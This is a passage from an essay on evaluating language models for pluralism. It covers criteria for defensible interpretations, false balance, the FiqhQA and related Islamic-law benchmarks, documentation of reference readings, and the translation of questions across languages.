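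The harm from reasoning is surprising, since a model that takes more steps has more chances to find another defensible answer. The model may use those steps to choose one answer and then leave the others out of its reply. Single-reference benchmarks reward this behaviour, so training models to do well on them could encourage it. Evaluators should test models both with and without reasoning, because a result from one mode may not hold in the other.

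How bad such results are depends on what counts as acknowledging a dispute. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of 21 disputes over credit, such as who invented printing with movable type, uses a three-point scale:

- 0 if the reply presents one claimant, or none, as settled fact and doesn't suggest any dispute;
- 1 if it names a main claimant and at least one rival, or says that some people assign the credit differently;
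- 2 if it presents the credit as genuinely disputed.

The answer "Gutenberg invented movable type" would score 0. Adding that some people credit Choe Yun-ui, a Korean official, would raise the score to 1. A yes-or-no score would have to treat the second answer the same as either the first or a full account of the dispute.

The form of the question can also affect which answers a model gives. Korea's commemoration of early printing centres on a book, the *Jikji*, and the city of Cheongju, rather than on Choe. Asking *who* invented movable type may therefore not elicit the Korean claim, even if the model would have mentioned it when asked "where" or "when". *Same question, different history* notes this problem and recommends reporting the printing results with and without the Korean claimant.

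A record of a dispute, in Wikidata or elsewhere, doesn't show that every side is defensible. An evaluator needs a criterion for deciding which sides are.

### Four criteria for admitting a reading

#### The author's intention

Hirsch, one of the two critics of "The Tyger", gave the best-known defence of this criterion in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He distinguished a text's meaning from its significance. Meaning is "what the author meant by his use of a particular sign sequence" (quoted in Leschert, 1992, *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*). Significance is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a later reader's circumstances. Hirsch returned to the distinction in the introduction to *The Aims of Interpretation*.

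In 1985 William Brennan, a justice of the US Supreme Court, said that judges must ask what the words of the Constitution mean "in our time". An essay in Public Discourse objects that, on Hirsch's account, this confuses meaning with significance. An evaluator who followed Hirsch would list what the drafters may have meant separately from how later generations have applied the text.

If the criterion is what the author meant, a text has only one correct meaning in principle, but the evidence about the author often supports more than one hypothesis. A reference set could include all the plausible ones. To judge whether a reading is plausible, an evaluator can check whether the language of the author's time permitted it, whether it accounts for all the words, and whether it suits the genre. The criterion works less well for a text with many or unknown authors. It is also hard to apply to scripture,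 because a believer may hold that God meant more by a verse than the prophet who wrote it down.

#### Acceptance by an interpretive community

Fish agrees that readers are right to rule out some interpretations but denies that the text rules them out. His main example is William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily". Another critic had said that nobody could seriously read one scene in it as a description of an Eskimo. Fish accepts that critics would dismiss this reading, but he argues that they would do so only because they have no recognised method that would produce it. If someone found a letter in which Faulkner confessed to believing he was an Eskimo changeling, Fish argues, scholars would soon reinterpret all his work in that light.

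The letter would be evidence of what Faulkner meant, which is what Hirsch would ask for, so the example supports Fish less than it first seems to. Fish would answer that letters count as evidence only because literary scholars currently accept them. He shows that their standards change. Critics once dismissed a book simply for studying the reader's responses, and later held regular conferences on the subject. A reference set built on this criterion should therefore state its date.

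M. H. Abrams objected in Partisan Review (1979) that if every reading strategy confirms itself, no reading is right and there is only agreement among people who share a strategy. This is a serious objection to Fish's theory of meaning, but it matters less to an evaluator, who can use interpretive communities to find readings without accepting the theory.

#### The interpreter's own history

*Truth and Method* (Gadamer, 1975; first published in German in 1960) is more concerned with how understanding happens than with which readings to allow. Readers approach a text with inherited assumptions, which Gadamer calls prejudices, without meaning that they are necessarily bad. "[H]istory does not belong to us," Gadamer writes; "we belong to it". A reader's horizon is what they can see from their position in history, and it fuses with the text's horizon when they understand the text. Translators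 can't avoid interpreting either, since they have to play down or suppress some features of the original to bring out another.

*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) extends the idea to language models, whose "horizon" comes from statistical patterns in their training data rather than lived experience. The idea also applies to evaluators, since their own backgrounds shape which readings seem obvious to them.

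Gadamer doesn't hold that all readings are equally good, and *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* calls Hirsch's charge of relativism against him unfounded. Gadamer's translators explain that understanding someone's view means seriously considering whether it has some validity for oneself. This suggests that a reading should count as defensible if its supporters have let the text and other readers challenge their assumptions, though Gadamer didn't propose this as a criterion. Graders would find it hard to apply to a single sentence, but they could apply it to the written record of an interpretive school.

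#### Support among people surveyed

Under the last criterion, a reading is defensible if enough people hold it. This criterion is easy to state and to repeat, and it suits questions of value, where everyone affected deserves a say. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a survey gives the same weight to people who have never opened a text as to people who have studied it for decades.

### Three hard cases

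A 1997 bestseller claimed that readers can find hidden predictions of modern events in the Hebrew Bible by picking out letters at regular intervals. This fringe reading has many adherents.

The Karaites are a small Jewish movement that rejects the authority of the rabbis' oral law. The book of Exodus forbids boiling a kid in its mother's milk. Rabbis read this as a general ban on combining meat and milk, while many Karaites read it more narrowly. Karaite scholars have defended their interpretations of scripture for more than a thousand years.

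The third case is a well-supported fact that many people deny: that human activity has caused global warming.

| Criterion | Hidden codes | Karaite reading | Denial of human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's intention | Out, if the authors were human | In, if it is a plausible account of what the lawgiver meant | No verdict |
| Interpretive community | Depends on the community | In | Depends on the community |
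| Interpreter's own history | Probably out | In | No verdict |
| Survey support | In, if enough people believe it | Usually out | In, if enough people believe it |

Ancient scribes can hardly have meant to predict the news of the 20th century. But a believer can reply that God did, so an evaluator who relies on intention has to say whose intention counts. Popularity doesn't make the code-seekers an interpretive community in Fish's sense. In Philosophy Now's interview *Stanley Fish*, he explains that sharing an interest, as *Star Wars* fans do, isn't enough. The code-seekers also share a procedure, though, so they might qualify as a community of their own, even if biblical scholars don't recognise it. The criterion drawn from Gadamer gives a better reason for leaving them out, because sceptics have used the same procedure to find "predictions" in *Moby-Dick*, which suggests that no text could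 ever prove a code-seeker wrong.

This reason needs careful handling, because respected traditions also have rules that protect a preferred meaning. Fish cites Augustine's advice to read as figurative any passage of scripture that doesn't seem to teach love or true faith, and to keep studying it until it does. Augustine's readings still belong in a reference set on Christian interpretation because, unlike the codes, they have a long record of debate among people who read the same passages differently.

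Survey support works worst for the Karaites. A random sample of 1,000 Jews would probably include only a handful of them, so almost any percentage threshold would exclude their school, even though the other three criteria can admit it.

Criteria made for texts work poorly for questions about global warming. An evaluator can't appeal to an author's intention, because the climate has no author, or use Gadamer's account of how people understand traditions to measure the effect of carbon dioxide. Acceptance by a community gives the right answer if the evaluator chooses climate scientists as the community, but Fish offers no neutral reason to choose them, since he holds that disagreements "are not settled by the facts". An evaluator who relied on a survey would have to count denial of warming as defensible wherever it is common enough.

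The evaluator therefore has to identify the kind of disagreement before choosing a criterion. Factual questions should be judged by the evidence, as specialists assess it. For texts, a sensible rule is to admit a reading if its supporters have a stated method and have defended it in writing against rivals. This rule admits the Karaites despite their small numbers, while a large following would not be nearly enough to admit the code-seekers. For questions about values, the evaluator can reasonably admit positions based on survey support, provided the threshold is low enough for minorities to pass. Surveys can also show how common a reading is after the evaluator has admitted it on other grounds.

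### False balance and false certainty

If a reference set accepts too many answers, it rewards false balance, and a model can score well by presenting denial of human-caused warming as a respectable alternative. A set that accepts too few rewards false certainty, such as presenting the rabbinic rule on meat and milk as the only Jewish reading of the verse against boiling a kid in its mother's milk.

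A test with only contested questions can't detect false balance. Suppose an evaluator adds 80 settled questions to 20 contested ones. One model says "experts disagree" every time, and another never does.

| | Says "experts disagree" every time | Never says it |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions handled correctly | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Settled questions handled correctly | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
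| Score on contested questions only | 100% | 0% |
| Score on all questions | 20% | 80% |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 50% |

Neither model can distinguish an open question from a settled one, and only the last row shows this. Publishing both rates is better still, because the two errors do different kinds of harm. False balance about a vaccine could lead someone to refuse it, while false certainty about religious law could lead someone to unknowingly break the rules of their own legal school.

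*DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models produce fallacious arguments, shows how to label the settled questions. It sorts 80 claims into factually true, consensus opinion, genuinely contested and factually false. Human-caused warming counts as factually true, as does the claim that Lake Baikal is the world's deepest freshwater lake. The number of people who deny a claim doesn't affect its label.

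A model can report a false belief without creating false balance. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC". The date is wrong, but the statement correctly reports what Ussher believed. A grader should therefore penalise a reply that asserts the date or treats it as a serious alternative to the scientific estimate, but not one that only attributes it to Ussher.

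*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes two practices that guard against both errors. The model should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, and it should point out when a user's view conflicts with the available evidence or with other reasonable views. A model that follows only the first practice might describe a user's denial of global warming as one perspective among many.

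A question's label can go out of date. Most geologists rejected continental drift in 1930, and a reference set from that year might have left it out as a fringe view, but it is now the settled answer. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* handles such changes by adding a hypothesis to the accepted facts once it is settled, while still recording who proposed it and that it was once a conjecture. Evaluators could update their answer keys the same way.

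### Who decides

Someone has to choose the criterion, and others can contest that choice too. If the evaluator appoints a panel of scholars, a critic can ask who chose the panel, and then who chose the people who chose it. Fish argues in his 1976 essay that no proof can end this regress. People can't prove to an outsider that they belong to the same interpretive community, because any evidence they offer also needs interpreting, so they can rely only on recognition by other members. Fish concludes that the choice is between an interpretation that isn't acknowledged as one and an interpretation "that is at least aware of itself".

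Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, worries that people will treat a model's reading of a text as the text's settled meaning. To prevent this, he wants outputs to include their sources, the limits of their scope and the values they assume. He also wants them to preserve defensible alternatives and let readers find the supporting passages. The same requirements suit a reference set, which also involves interpretation that others may take for fact.

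Stating the criterion openly largely stops the regress in practice. A critic who rejects it can substitute another, rescore the stored replies and see whether the models' ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, both sides can accept it while still disagreeing about the criterion. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish both rankings.

But stating a criterion openly doesn't make it a good one. A clear rule that accepts any belief held by 5% of the population would, in many countries, count denial of human-caused warming as defensible. The evaluator still has to give reasons for the rule, and the people it affects need a way to challenge it.

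Judges who can't agree still issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions for later use, as Xu and colleagues point out. A panel could handle disagreements over a reference set the same way. For the verse about the kid, the entry would set out the rabbinic and Karaite readings, the texts that support each, the names of the scholars who approved them, and the date of approval. It would also list any reading the panel rejected, with the reasons and the names of members who wanted to keep it.

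## Collecting the reference readings and stating whose they are

A panel can judge only the readings it is given. Evaluators collect these from opinion surveys, recruited participants, public discussions, a tradition's own scholars and texts, and language models. These sources differ in cost and in what they miss, and the choice of source limits which kind of pluralism the evaluator can test.

| Source | What it captures | What it leaves out | Main cost |
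|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | How many people in a population choose each answer | Answers missing from the questionnaire; most people's reasons | Low for published data, high for a new survey in several countries |
| Recruited participants | Views on the evaluator's own questions, with reasons | Positions that nobody on the panel holds or hears about | Payment and time for every new question |
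| Public discussions | Arguments in people's own words | People who don't post; how common each view is | Sorting, merging and checking the posts |
| Scholars and texts | Readings with their arguments and authorities, however few people hold them | What ordinary members believe; schools with few accessible books | Specialists' time |
| Lists written by a model | Many candidate readings within minutes | Readings that are rare in the training data | Low, until people check the list |

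### Surveys, participants, forums and models

Distributional pluralism requires the share of a population that holds each view, which only surveys of representative samples provide. Wu and Bodhwani list the main collections. GlobalOpinionQA takes national shares from the World Values Survey and a global survey by the Pew Research Center, while OpinionQA uses a Pew panel of Americans and divides it into 60 groups by traits such as age, education and party. Survey results can hide views that the questionnaire doesn't offer as answers. For example, someone who wants car-free streets only at weekends may have to tick "expand" or "keep". Some countries also have no public records of individual survey responses. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts a country's opinions by combining a model's answers for different demographic groups, but the researchers couldn't check the groups from 17 countries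 because these records were missing.

Evaluators who recruit participants can ask them exactly what they want to know. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited a US-representative sample of 1,208 people for a study of 60 questions. The PRISM project had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 models and give feedback. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents can't select a view they are never shown. If every reply recommends more car-free streets, even participants from 75 countries can only say which version they like best. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking people for their own answers before showing them any.

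Public discussions contain views that a questionnaire's designer might not think of. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines Reddit, which has a huge range of natural language but little structure, with Kialo, which arranges arguments for and against a claim in a tree but keeps them very short. It contains 3,810 arguments for 762 positions on 100 controversial topics. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) also builds reference sets from discussions. Neither approach shows how many people hold a view, since a few users may write most of the posts and a reply isn't an endorsement. An evaluator who uses one country's forum should name that forum's users, rather than "the public", as the human reference.

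A model can list readings much faster than people can. For the ValuePrism collection, a model proposed values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations that people had described. Human reviewers validated the proposals, which yielded 218,000 entries. Reviewers are good at rejecting bad entries but may not notice missing ones. In *PERSPECTRA*'s tests, models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, so a model might list "car-free streets hurt some shops, but the city should expand them anyway" as two views. If a model is tested against a list that it or a similar model wrote, the list and the model's answers may omit the same readings, which would make coverage look excellent. It is safer to have a model suggest candidates and people decide which to admit.

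### FiqhQA and the four Sunni schools of law

The most useful source for an interpretive tradition's readings is usually the tradition itself. Sunni Islam has four major schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which recognise one another as valid. They draw on the same scriptures but use different methods, and often reach different rulings. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* describes Islamic law's codified schools, documented chains of transmission, formal grades of certainty and institutions of recognised scholars. These let an evaluator look up who holds a ruling and on what grounds, and record how certain its supporters consider it.

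Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, built FiqhQA around these schools (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence). With advice from a specialist, they extracted rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, an Arabic reference work that sets out the schools' positions by topic. The rulings cover prayer, fasting, purification, charity, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce. They chose established rulings rather than fatwas, which scholars adapt to a person's circumstances. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, which native Arabic speakers checked. GPT-4o then translated the questions and answers into English, and human annotators checked the translations. FiqhQA has 120 questions in each language, each with four answers, one per school, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

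One question is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet Muhammad did this for the Najashi, a king of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founders of two of the schools, held that this was a privilege of the Prophet and is not prescribed for others. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founders of the other two, held that it is prescribed. They relied on two authentic hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said or did) and argued that anyone who calls the prayer a privilege needs evidence.

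Six models answered the questions according to a named school, so this tests steerable pluralism. GPT-4o rated each reply against the reference answer as fully correct, partly correct or fully wrong. The table gives the results for the best three models. Fanar is an Arabic-English model from Qatar.

| Model and language | Hanafi, fully correct | Maliki, fully correct | Shafi'i, fully correct | Hanbali, fully correct | Average, fully correct | Average, fully wrong |
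|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% | 46% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 26% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% | 28% | 24% |

The other three models were fully correct on 15% to 24% of the English questions and 6% to 9% of the Arabic ones.

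#### Differences between schools

In Atif and colleagues' English results, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on the Hanafi school than on the Maliki. Gemini's gap was nearly as large, at 16 points, though they write that Gemini and Fanar don't show this disparity. They suspect it arises because the web has more Hanafi material, for example on the site IslamQA.org.

The answer key could also explain GPT-4o's Hanafi lead. The team knows the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries as a result, so more errors may remain in the other schools' answers. But the English answers are translations of the Arabic ones, so such errors would probably lower the scores in both languages. In Arabic, the lead shrinks to between one and four points, which chance could easily produce with 120 questions per school. The training data is therefore a more likely explanation than the key, though the test can't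 rule out either.

#### Differences between languages

Every model had fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, although the questions were originally in Arabic. For GPT-4o and Fanar, most of the lost answers became partly correct rather than wrong. GPT-4o's share of fully wrong answers rose by two points, and Fanar's fell by two. Gemini's rose by seven points, about half the drop in its fully correct answers. Atif and colleagues note that the judge may rate a reply as partly correct because it adds relevant information, so Arabic replies could be rated lower for being longer.

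The grading was also less reliable in Arabic. On a sample, agreement between human graders was 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic, where 1 is perfect agreement. FiqhQA therefore gives good evidence that Arabic replies matched the key less closely, but only weak evidence that GPT-4o and Fanar misinformed Arabic speakers more often. Gemini and the three weaker models did make more outright errors in Arabic. Gemma 2, the worst affected, went from 38% in English to 58% in Arabic.

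#### When the models abstained

Atif and colleagues also tested whether the three best models would decline to answer when unsure. They used 12 questions per school in each language, and told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, or else "go to jail". In a stricter version, the user also warned that any mistake would get the user imprisoned and fined.

With the milder prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and made almost no errors on the rest, but it declined only 20% of the English questions. GPT-4o answered every English question and got about 45% wrong. The stricter prompt made GPT-4o decline 38% of the Arabic questions, though it still answered 30% incorrectly. With the stricter prompt, Fanar declined 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of the English ones, down from 25% with the milder prompt.

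These swings suggest that abstention depended heavily on the language and the wording, and not just on the models' knowledge. Without any instruction to abstain, only 23% of Gemini's Arabic answers on the full set were fully wrong, so when it declined nine in ten questions in Arabic, it probably withheld many answers that would have been at least partly right.

#### How far to trust FiqhQA

GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, translated them, graded the replies and was one of the models under test. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns that this makes the evaluation circular. The concern is serious for GPT-4o's first place, since the judge might favour wording like its own. It is less serious for comparisons of a single model's results across schools, because the rulings came from an encyclopedia and people checked them.

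Two schools can also use the same word for different rulings. In the Hanafi school, *wajib* names a specific degree of obligation, whereas the other schools use it as a synonym for *fard* (duty). The judge's instructions didn't mention this, so the judge may have credited some replies that matched the reference answer only in wording.

*IslamicMMLU* is a useful check with newer models, although its Arabic multiple-choice questions are easier than writing out a ruling. GPT-4o scored lowest on the Hanafi school (75.9%) and highest on the Hanbali (83.7%), so its Hanafi lead in English is evidently not a general strength. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored between 87% and 92% on all four schools.

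Abdelaal and colleagues also wrote 800 questions that don't name a school and offer four valid answers, one from each school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, but GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models that specialise in Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32% to 33% of the time. So a Maliki who doesn't mention a school could receive another school's ruling. The models could reply only with a single letter, so the test shows which school they default to but not whether they would mention the others in a normal answer.

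### What specialist sources cost

FiqhQA covers only Sunni schools, and mainly worship. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also covers the Twelver and Zaydi schools, which are Shi'i, and the Zahiri school. A professor of Islamic law read 38 books from some 1,200 years of legal writing and extracted 271 question-answer pairs, which the team later turned into 718 test items. Nobody repeated the extraction independently. Elmahjub and colleagues considered this unnecessary because the answers came straight from authoritative texts, but two specialists could choose different passages or summarise the same one differently.

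The team chose 38 books from 60 candidates using stated criteria. Each book had to have authority in its school, judged by its use in teaching and by how often later jurists cite it. The team also aimed for a spread of periods, subjects and genres, but ten of the books are Hanafi and only two are Zahiri, partly because the large Sunni schools have more digitised texts. Unless a book was indispensable, the team avoided it if it circulates widely online, since models may have memorised it. This is sensible for a test of reasoning, but a school's best-known books are often the ones its members consult most, so the rule could make a reference set less representative.

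Abdelaal and colleagues used models for most of the reading instead. Three models extracted 2,163 rulings from one encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools, a fourth checked them against the text, and the team generated 4,000 questions from the rulings. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the questions. He approved 207, asked for minor changes to three and rejected three, two of them for attributing a ruling to the wrong school. The error rate was low, and the method required much less specialist work per question. However, the encyclopedia leaves out minority opinions within each school and regional differences, and checking individual questions wouldn't reveal those gaps.

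For a small reference set, an evaluator could combine these methods. A model would search several texts for candidate readings, and two specialists from each school would check the wording and attribution of their own school's readings and add anything missing. The specialists' school matters because a Hanafi jurist may not notice that a summary of the Maliki position omits a condition.

### Whose readings they are

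"The Hanafi position" can mean the ruling in the school's authoritative books or what people who follow the school believe. FiqhQA records the ruling in the books. An evaluator who wanted to know what followers believe would have to survey Hanafi Muslims, some of whom may not know or follow the formal ruling. Both are legitimate human references, but a model could match only one of them.

Wu and Bodhwani's survey shows which human references researchers have used. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related topics, they found 29 that tested one of the three kinds of pluralism against evidence from a stated group of people. They sorted these papers into a matrix by kind of pluralism and by whether the human reference was an undivided population, countries or regions, or subgroups. The matrix has 38 entries because some papers belong in more than one cell.

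| | Undivided population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

All four Overton entries use an undivided population. None of the papers tested whether a model covers the readings that people in a particular country or members of a particular religion consider defensible. The zeros mean only that Wu and Bodhwani found no qualifying work by October 2026. They didn't have a second person classify the papers independently, and they describe one of the four Overton entries as borderline.

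To fill the gap, they propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting each group's answers, and recording which answers each group finds relevant or defensible. This would separate readings that all the groups accept from those that only one accepts. It would also stop a model from earning credit for a stereotype, because a position would count as a group's own only if its members supported it.

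Benchmarks such as FiqhQA would probably fall outside the matrix, because Wu and Bodhwani leave out communities and abstract perspectives unless a paper also tests against a named group of people. This makes sense for a survey about human preferences, but a scholar's documented ruling is often better evidence than a poll for a question about legal schools.

#### Errors that cancel out

A result for a whole population can hide serious errors about the groups within it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses two equal groups. This can happen because the population's share is the sum of each group's share multiplied by the group's size:

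P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P_H(y | x, g)

Here w_g is the fraction of the population in group g. When both groups have a weight of 0.5, swapping their shares of 80% and 20% leaves the sum unchanged. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Between the original and swapped shares, it is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group.

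The errors cancel completely only because the groups are equal in size. If the first group made up 60% of the population, the human total would be 56% and the model's 44%, a distance of 0.12, which is still only a fifth of the error within each group.

A model can also attribute rulings to the wrong scholarly traditions. Suppose it says that the Hanafi and Maliki schools prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person, and that the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools don't. This is wrong about all four schools, but if the key listed only the rulings, the answer would get full marks for coverage because it contains both. Only a separate check of the attributions would reveal the error.

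### How finely to divide readings and groups

The four schools give only two different rulings on the funeral prayer. A reply that gives only the Hanafi and Maliki positions covers half the reference set whether an evaluator counts schools or rulings, because those two schools agree. If the reply also gives the Shafi'i position, it covers three of the four schools but both rulings. Both counts are valid, but counting schools measures whether readers from any of the schools would find their own represented, while counting rulings measures whether a reader would see every ruling.

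Splitting a reading also changes its weight. In the car-free streets example, three equally weighted readings count for a third each. If the evaluator splits "expand with exemptions" into exemptions for disabled drivers and exemptions for deliveries, each of the four readings counts for a quarter. Exemptions now make up half of the total instead of a third, although nobody's opinion has changed. A reply that covers only the other two positions would drop from 67% coverage to 50%.

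Weighting readings by survey share prevents a reading from gaining weight when it is split. If 30% of residents want exemptions and the evaluator splits them into groups of 20% and 10%, their combined weight is still 30%. But under this weighting a reading with few supporters counts for very little, which suits Overton pluralism poorly and a small school such as the Karaites even worse. Evaluators who prefer equal weights need a rule for splitting. A workable one is to list two versions separately only if they would lead to different actions or if supporters of one would reject the other.

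Readings from small groups of people are imprecise. If half of a survey's 1,200 respondents favour a proposal, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Dividing the respondents by two sexes, five age bands and four religions creates 40 groups averaging 30 people, and the margin for a group of that size is about 18 points. Many apparent differences between such groups would be due to chance. A model trained or graded on those differences could learn to exaggerate how much the groups disagree.

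Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of people in each group and the uncertainty of each estimate, and comparing the finer division with a coarser one on the same questions. Researchers can also use statistical methods that pull the estimates for small groups towards the average of similar groups, provided they state their assumptions. Questions on which the groups agree are worth keeping in the test, because a model that invents a disagreement misrepresents people as much as one that hides a real one.

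### Why a language is a poor label for a tradition

An answer's language does not identify the tradition behind it, so Arabic answers can't be treated as the Islamic view, or English ones as the Western view. Every question in FiqhQA has four Arabic answers, and the same four in English. Arabic is also the language of many Shi'i legal works, and the first language of millions of Christians. English readings differ too. All three translators in PaliBench wrote in English, as did the translators who chose "virgin" and those who chose "young woman" in Isaiah 7:14.

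A single tradition can also span many languages. Hanafi Muslims speak Turkish, Urdu, Bengali and Uzbek, among others. One of the Hanafi works in *IslamicLegalBench*, *al-Fatawa al-Hindiyya*, is an Arabic compendium from Mughal India, so you can't tell from a book's language where its authors lived or what its readers spoke at home.

Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable stand-ins for culture. Zaghouani similarly argues that a model that can write in a language doesn't necessarily understand the cultures that use it. He also cites work on Arabic hate speech and political stance in which differences of dialect and culture affected both the models' performance and the validity of the annotators' labels. An evaluator who hires three Arabic speakers from Cairo shouldn't describe the reference set as representing Arabic speakers in general.

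The reference set should have separate fields for language and tradition, and the test should ask about each tradition in each language. If an evaluator asks about Maliki law only in Arabic and Hanafi law only in Urdu, any difference in accuracy could come from either the language or the school. Asking about both schools in both languages, as FiqhQA does with Arabic and English, lets the evaluator compare schools within a language and languages within a school.

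### What a report should state

Wu and Bodhwani want every resource for testing pluralism to document who was in the sample, which of their attributes it kept, what the unit of aggregation was, how it encoded disagreement, and which answers were available to choose from or generate. Zaghouani adds the variety of the language, including its dialect, the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators, the setting in which people produced the texts, and the reasons for selecting them. For interpretive traditions, the report should also identify the authorities behind each reading. Filled in for FiqhQA, the main entries would look like this:

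| What to state | FiqhQA |
|---|---|
| Kind of pluralism | Steerable: the prompt names a school |
| Human reference | Jurists of four Sunni schools, as an encyclopedia reports their rulings; no survey of followers |
| Source | Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia |
| Selection and checking | The research team, with one specialist's advice; native Arabic speakers checked the questions and answers |
| Grain | One answer per school, even where schools agree |
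| Languages | Arabic, with an English translation that people checked |
| Use of models | GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, translated them, graded replies and took the test |
| Known gaps | Shi'i schools; most law outside worship and marriage; differences in legal terms between schools |

The report should also give a version number for the reference readings. Atif and colleagues have invited specialists to send corrections to FiqhQA, and a corrected answer could change a model's score even if the model's replies stay the same.

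## Putting the same question in several languages and collecting the answers

FiqhQA can compare a model's Arabic and English answers only because each question has the same content in both languages. Keeping the content the same is harder than it seems. How a tester collects the answers also matters, because changing the answer format or slightly rewording a question can alter a model's answers as much as switching languages does.

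### Where the wording comes from

Machine translation is the cheapest way to put a question into another language, and for political opinions it can work about as well as an official version. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with translations from DeepL, a commercial translation system. DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently, but the overall pattern held. With the official versions, thirteen differences between languages were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a handful of statements, and twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust with DeepL's versions.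 Individual results were less dependable. On the economic axis, Qwen-2.5 scored 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official versions, but 1.1 points further right with DeepL's.

Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, found something similar for questions with right answers. They compared DeepL's translations of three benchmarks with ChatGPT's. The two sets received almost equal automatic quality scores, 0.821 and 0.819 out of 1. Yet in 22.6% of cases a model answered a question correctly in one translation and incorrectly in the other. Such changes tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, but they can't be relied on to do so in a test with thirty contested questions.

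Large surveys of people, such as the European Social Survey, translate their questions as a team instead. Two translators work separately from the same source text. A reviewer goes through both drafts with them, someone with final authority settles any differences that remain, and interviewers test the translation on a few respondents. The team also records why it chose each wording. This is slow and expensive, but a small evaluation can borrow parts of it. Before looking at any responses, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 official Spanish statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten. Leaving those ten out didn't reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English.

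Even an excellent translation can change how hard a question is. Thellmann and colleagues point to WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a gap with one of two nouns. Completing the English sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" requires some understanding of trophies and suitcases. In French, the adjective agrees with the noun, so the masculine *grand* shows that the answer is *trophée*, because *valise* is feminine.

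Sometimes only a short frame needs translating. An evaluator who asks about Isaiah 7:14 can quote the verse in Hebrew every time and translate only "What does this verse mean?" Native speakers can check that one sentence in dozens of languages within a few days. Chen and Jumelet (2026) used this approach in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* for a grammar test in 101 languages. One model translated the frame, "The following is a sentence in [Language]", and another checked the result. Chen and Jumelet still couldn't produce the full sentence in 14 of the languages. For 12 of these, including Gothic and Hittite, they shortened it to a statement naming the language, and for Egyptian and Phrygian they used a phrase that survives in ancient sources.

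The remaining option is to have native speakers write questions from scratch. Zaghouani recommends native texts for research on society and culture because a translated test keeps the categories and assumptions of its source language. A question written in Cairo about a local dispute will sound natural and matter to people there. But it has no counterpart in English, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether a model's answer depends on the language or the topic. An evaluator who wants to compare languages needs translated questions, and can add native ones to find out which disputes the translated set leaves out.

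### Same statement or same function

Zaghouani distinguishes two meanings of "the same question". Texts are semantically equivalent if they express the same propositional content, and functionally equivalent if they serve similar purposes in their own societies.

American pollsters often ask people whether they are liberal or conservative. The obvious French translation of "liberal" is *libéral*, but in French politics that word usually suggests support for free markets. An American who wants higher taxes on the rich might well choose "liberal", while a French person with the same opinions would reject *libéral*. To measure the same thing, a French pollster asks people to place themselves between left and right, which is not a translation of the American question.

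An accurate translation can have the same problem. "How often do you attend religious services?" is easy to translate into Arabic, but many Muslim communities expect only men to attend Friday prayers at the mosque, so a woman who rarely goes may be as devout as a weekly churchgoer.

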